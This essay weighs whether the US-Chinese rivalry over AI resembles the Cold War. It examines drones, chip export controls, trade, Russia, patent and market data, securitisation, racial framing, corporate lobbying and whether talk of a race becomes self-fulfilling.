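In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the film-maker and technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that AI-guided drones are changing what makes a country powerful, because a weapon without a crew can be smaller, cheaper and disposable. He says a country's power will depend on how many drones it can build, how good its AI is, how much battlefield data it has for training, and whether its armed forces will give up older weapons. He thinks superpower status will require investment comparable to American and Soviet spending on nuclear weapons. He expects China to benefit most, though it lacks good battlefield data.

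His figures show a gap in drone manufacturing more clearly than a gap in AI, since people still pilot many of Ukraine's drones. He writes that Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon hopes to have 300,000 by 2027. He puts Chinese production at 8 million to 15 million, but this appears to include civilian drones.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also takes the rivalry seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s. A shorter version, *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, adds that strategic doctrine and arms control eventually made the Cold War more stable, and that AI has neither. Ferguson proposes a détente, or relaxation of tension, based on AI arms control.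 He thinks this would also ease the pressure on companies to behave ruthlessly.

Charles Ferguson considers such treaties unwise because governments can conceal software and training data. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China would ignore the rules and gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in both leading AI models and the hardware to run them. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a government can sign a treaty and cheat on a huge scale. But if China is as far behind as the institute says, the United States also has more room to be cautious.

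These essays make a reasonable case that both countries are building up and see each other as dangerous. They offer much less evidence that a particular Chinese decision led to an American one, or the reverse.

### Comparing the present with 1947 to 1991

An Ohio State University student thesis, *Cold War 2.0 or Just Hot Air?*, compared the AI rivalry with five defining features of the Cold War and found the similarities more compelling than the differences. That conclusion depends on how much weight each feature gets, because some fit much better than others.

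| Feature | The Cold War | The US-Chinese rivalry over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Each side promoted its system as a model for the world | American officials speak of democracy against autocracy, while Chinese plans stress economic growth |
| Blocs | NATO and the Warsaw Pact | The United States has many allies and China has few, and most other countries deal with both |
| Military standoff | Large armies faced each other in Germany, with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads behind them | The two forces watch each other mainly around Taiwan |
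| Economic separation | The superpowers traded very little | Washington restricts advanced chips, but other trade remains very large |
| Conflict through third parties | Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan | Ukraine, in part |

The ideological parallel is stronger on the American side. In *Narrating and Practising the US–China “Tech War”*, Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025) analysed official American statements on China and technology from January 2009 to March 2024 and found that a recurring theme was democracies against autocracies. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel points out that the Cold War contests over nuclear weapons and space involved morality and national prestige as well as military power, and he expects the same of AI. Some also fear that AI could make authoritarian government work better. A Belfer Center paper quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as suggesting that the Soviet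 Union might have won the Cold War if it had had data tools like Amazon's.

China's leaders use AI to watch and censor their people, but their plans for the technology are mostly practical. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes a national programme, AI+, that aims chiefly to use AI across industry, boost growth and cope with an ageing population. Unlike the Soviet Union, which supported communist parties around the world, China sells technology to governments of many kinds without asking them to become communist.

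Today's AI blocs only partly resemble those of the Cold War. The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI, and China has promoted its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. But He and Heeks report that even Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to fully support American export controls on China. South Korea's chief presidential adviser on AI wants "sovereign AI", in which the country would build everything from chips to models itself and offer the approach to others who distrust both powers. The ten-country Southeast Asian group ASEAN agreed in 2024 to work on AI with both the United States and China. Chatham House expects AI to become more multipolar and probably more fragmented.

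India, Egypt and many other countries refused to join either bloc in the original Cold War, so countries' refusal to choose sides now does not by itself disprove a new one. A bigger difference is that China has no equivalent of the Warsaw Pact. Its only formal military ally is North Korea.

The military confrontation has also been milder so far, though a war over Taiwan would change this immediately. By 1956, nine years after the Cold War began, the United States had fought Chinese and North Korean troops in Korea, both blocs had formed their alliances and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. In the nine years since China published its AI plan, American and Chinese forces have not fought each other, and the two countries' presidents met three times between May and November 2026.

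### Chip controls and ordinary trade

Export controls are the closest economic parallel with the Cold War. From 1950, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Transformer, the policy came partly from a belief that whoever first built AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

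Chips make an effective choke point because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors that only a few companies can design or make. The United States can also apply its rules to foreign factories, since most of them depend on American software or machinery. By contrast, anyone with a laptop can copy an AI program once it is public.

It is less clear how well the controls work. Charles Ferguson calls them a long-standing failure and says American and European companies helped to undermine them. When DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that performed about as well as some leading American ones, many commentators took it as proof that the controls could not hold China back. But He and Heeks report that officials in Washington think DeepSeek relied on American chips, which it could have bought before the rules took effect, obtained through shell companies or rented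 in other countries. If the officials are right, DeepSeek's success shows that the controls had loopholes, but not that chips are unimportant.

Washington has not settled on what the controls are for, either. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, agreed with him, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits. It is hard to imagine anyone in the 1950s making a similar argument for selling America's best computers to the Soviet Union.

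The comparison with the Cold War is weakest on trade. Outside advanced technology, the American and Chinese economies are far more closely connected than the American and Soviet economies ever were. The United States and China traded about $580 billion in goods in 2024, whereas American trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year. Bode and colleagues note that the United States and China also extended their agreement on scientific cooperation for five years in December 2024, after two short renewals.

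The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a proxy war. The United States has armed Ukraine, and Russian drones contain Chinese parts. But Russia invaded for its own reasons, and Ukraine's drone makers have also depended heavily on Chinese components. Charles Ferguson suggests that China probably gets battlefield data from Russia and Iran to train its military AI. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence.

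### Where Russia fits

Most writers since Straub have described China, not Russia, as America's opponent, and researchers have tended to do the same. The review by He and Heeks left out publications that used "AI Cold War" for relations between Russia and the United States, so it can't show how often writers still describe Russia as a main rival.

Charles Ferguson writes that Russia is in the worst position of any major power. He says about a million people, including many of the best educated, left after the invasion of Ukraine, and that Russia now lags in chips, data centres and advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, by contrast, describes the United States as "indisputably in an AI arms race" with both China and Russia. It emphasises that Russia and the United States together hold 90 per cent of the world's nuclear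 weapons.

Both views can be right, because they concern different dangers. A country does not need excellent AI to make its nuclear forces less safe. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear launch if an attack destroyed the Soviet leadership. It ran on computers far weaker than a modern phone. Russia also has years of experience with drones in a major war, which China lacks. Leaving Russia out makes sense in a discussion of chips and leading AI models, but much less sense in one about weapons.

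### Are there really two AI superpowers?

Bryson and Malikova tested the claim that the United States and China are the only two AI powers that matter. They identified companies that had registered at least two international patents in 2019 in a category covering much of AI, then looked up the stock-market value of each publicly traded company on 10 September 2020. They sorted the results into the United States, China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world.

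The United States was ahead of the other three regions combined on both measures. Europe had about as many patents as China, and the rest of the world had more than Europe and China together. He and Heeks give the American companies' market value as $9.8 billion and the Chinese companies' as $1.5 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, but the ratio is still more than six to one.

Bryson and Malikova began their study after noticing a misleading chart at policy conferences. The chart made China look nearly equal to the United States by grouping companies from all over Asia under the label "China". Someone had added that label after the original research. An academic reported showing the chart to 20 Dutch ambassadors.

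The authors acknowledge the limits of their data and write that they "certainly have not proven that there is no new cold war". Their method also understates China, because Huawei, one of the largest patent holders, is not listed on a stock exchange and so added nothing to China's market value. The figures are now old. NDTV's *The New AI Cold War* says China now produces about 36 per cent of the world's AI research publications, though it still depends on foreign chips.

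Bryson and Malikova show that a popular argument for Europe to side with the United States and treat American technology companies leniently relied on a false picture of how AI companies and patents were distributed. Even perfect figures could not settle whether there is a cold war, because they measure strength and not hostility. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War. Malikova works on competition policy for the European Commission, which was preparing new rules for those technology companies at the time. The paper discloses this, and its data are public, so others can check the result.

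### Security language and race

To study the "AI Cold War" argument, He and Heeks searched two academic databases for the term and read the 62 relevant publications they found from 2024 or earlier, along with major reports from governments and think tanks. Their main concept is securitisation, which means presenting something as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified.

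Writers who accept the phrase mostly point to the military uses of civilian AI, growing defence investment and the contest between democracy and autocracy. Critics say it exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology companies and defence contractors, and makes cooperation on research and regulation harder. He and Heeks did not count how many publications took each view, so their review cannot show which is more common. Searching for the phrase would also have missed researchers who study the same rivalry but don't think the phrase is worth using.

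The review cites some weak evidence against Chinese strength, such as an index of "government AI readiness" that ranked the United States first and China 23rd in 2024. The index is designed to measure how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, so a country can rank low and still build excellent drones. The review explains what people mean by "AI Cold War" better than it shows how strong China is.

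Alarming language in American or Chinese documents shows that officials are asking for unusual powers or money, which is a good reason to check their evidence. It does not show that the alarm is unjustified, because a government can securitise a real threat as easily as an imaginary one.

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race also draws on old racial fears. Such talk often presents China and the West as civilisations bound to clash, and repeats earlier European and American fears that China would overrun or control them. According to He and Heeks, McInerney also sees parallels with the 1980s, when violence against Asian Americans rose and Americans worried about Japanese technology.

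McInerney interprets language but does not measure how much it affects policy. American politicians also demonised the Soviet Union, so hostility to a rival government isn't enough to show racism. The evidence is stronger when speakers treat Chinese people or culture as the threat, or when people fall under suspicion because of their ancestry. He and Heeks cite the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic spying that covered much more than AI and that critics accused of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists became so anxious that they considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants.

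### AI as electricity

Michael Horowitz, who has compared AI with electricity, nonetheless predicted an AI arms race in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018). He thought it was unlikely to be a face-off between the United States and China. He expected many races, because AI is software with overlapping civilian and military uses, and many countries and even violent groups can develop it.

The comparison also affects how governments might regulate AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that treating AI like nuclear technology raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

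Comparing AI to electricity helps predict how widely AI will spread, but is little help in predicting whether countries will fight over it. Oil is also a general-purpose resource, and the United States cut off Japan's supply in 1941, which helped to bring on the war in the Pacific. Advanced chips are more like oil than electricity because a few suppliers can withhold them. The National Institute for Public Policy agrees with Horowitz that AI is a general-purpose technology, but concludes that the great powers are in an industrial contest over what is needed to produce it. The electricity comparison therefore weakens the case for seeing AI as something two countries stockpile like missiles, but does not show that their rivalry is harmless.

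### Did companies sell the story?

Many critics think technology companies promote the race because it brings them contracts and protects them from regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes this argument in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* and adds that the story of a race also helps companies avoid scrutiny of military products.

There is plenty of evidence that companies use the argument. Transformer, drawing on a forthcoming academic paper, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr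 Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. No published estimate of military spending supports that ratio. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and in January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, and used it to support requests as different as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Companies have also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, claims that AI rules would help China gain superiority. It raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Niall Ferguson. Meta set up two funds of its own and paid for a group that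 ran advertisements about the race.

This record is strong evidence that companies repeat the story and hope to profit from it, but weaker evidence that they caused the rivalry. The companies disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic says it means withholding chips, while Nvidia says it means selling them. The 2022 controls cost Nvidia sales, so they are hard to explain as something the whole industry wanted.

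The timing doesn't support the idea of a corporate plot either. Bode and colleagues trace the change in official American language to Obama's second term, which began in 2013, several years before most of these campaigns. They found no grand plan behind it. Officials, analysts and academics gradually stopped describing trade with China as a path to peace and began describing it as a danger. Companies may well have amplified this change and steered it towards their own products. To show that lobbying changed policy, researchers would need to compare politicians who changed position after hearing the companies' argument with similar politicians who had not heard it.

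The critics also have interests in this debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded CSET and RAND, which both influenced Biden's China policy. These ties do not make Transformer's account false, and it criticises ideas that its funder helped to spread.

### Does the story make itself come true?

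Critics also fear that talk of a race could create one. If American leaders keep saying they must dominate AI, Chinese leaders may conclude they have to respond, and their response will seem to prove the Americans right. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, makes this case most fully. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind who leads the project, accepts that countries will compete but thinks the arms-race label encourages nationalism and discourages collaboration. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressure can lock countries into such contests as much as real need can, which fits the history of the missile gap.

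Not all of the anthology's contributors reject competition. Japan's former foreign minister Taro Kono warns that medium-sized countries can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. The Bennett School of Public Policy's follow-up essay, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), urges countries to secure a place in international production networks instead of trying to win the race. The anthology's arguments and historical comparisons cannot show how often a label has changed what a government did.

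There is some evidence of the mechanism in China. In the summer of 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, according to Transformer. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar cited by He and Heeks, thinks China's central government presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local officials, companies and the public, and that American and Chinese alarm reinforce each other.

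He and Heeks cite a review of Chinese-language articles in which most of the defence experts expected the United States to keep its lead in military AI. This suggests that Chinese military specialists are watching American capabilities, but they would probably do so whether or not American politicians used the word "race".

The critics' two main claims, that China is not racing and that talk of a race can create one, are also in tension. Transformer argues that China is not racing towards AGI. The AI+ programme does not mention AGI, the government has not concentrated the country's computing power for such a project, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths". If that is correct, years of American talk about a race have not yet led China to join one. China has worked harder to make its own chips, but the export controls gave it a reason to do so apart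 from the talk.

A cold-war mood could also do harm by hindering agreements. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* argues that effective AI rules would need intrusive monitoring, which rivals are less likely to accept in such a mood. That is probably true generally, but the superpowers did accept inspectors under their 1987 missile treaty.

### Telling a cause from a description

If the story drives the rivalry, alarm should rise before the other country does anything new, and spending or restrictions should follow. If it mostly describes the rivalry, alarm should instead follow the other country's actions and fade when that country falls behind. The gradual change that Bode and colleagues found fits either explanation, because China's economy and technology were advancing over the same years. Bode and colleagues dispute the realist view that a rising power and an established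 one will become rivals whatever they say about each other.

American alarm about Japan in the 1980s is a useful comparison. Commentators described Japan as a technological rival that might overtake the United States, and in 1987 the US government put heavy tariffs on some Japanese electronics. No cold war followed, and the alarm faded in the 1990s as Japan's economy stalled. This suggests that such stories can worsen a trade dispute but are not enough to produce a military rivalry. Japan was an American ally, though, so the same story might do more damage between countries that already distrust each other.

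If words matter most, friendlier language between Washington and Beijing in 2026 should be followed by smaller budgets or looser controls. The first sign points the other way, since the United States tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Internal documents would be better evidence than speeches or timing. A Chinese budget memorandum would support the claim that Cold War talk is self-fulfilling if it cited an American speech, and would count against it if it cited a new American weapon.

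Opinion polls so far provide little evidence about the "AI Cold War" idea. Niall Ferguson cites one in which two-thirds of Americans, and 60 per cent of Trump voters, were concerned about how quickly AI was developing, while 76 per cent of Americans thought it needed regulation. As he reports them, these questions were about AI in general, and people may want slower development but still want to stay ahead of China. Researchers could learn more by asking whether the United States should slow down if China did not. They could also tell a random half of the respondents that the two countries were in a race, to see whether that changed their answers.
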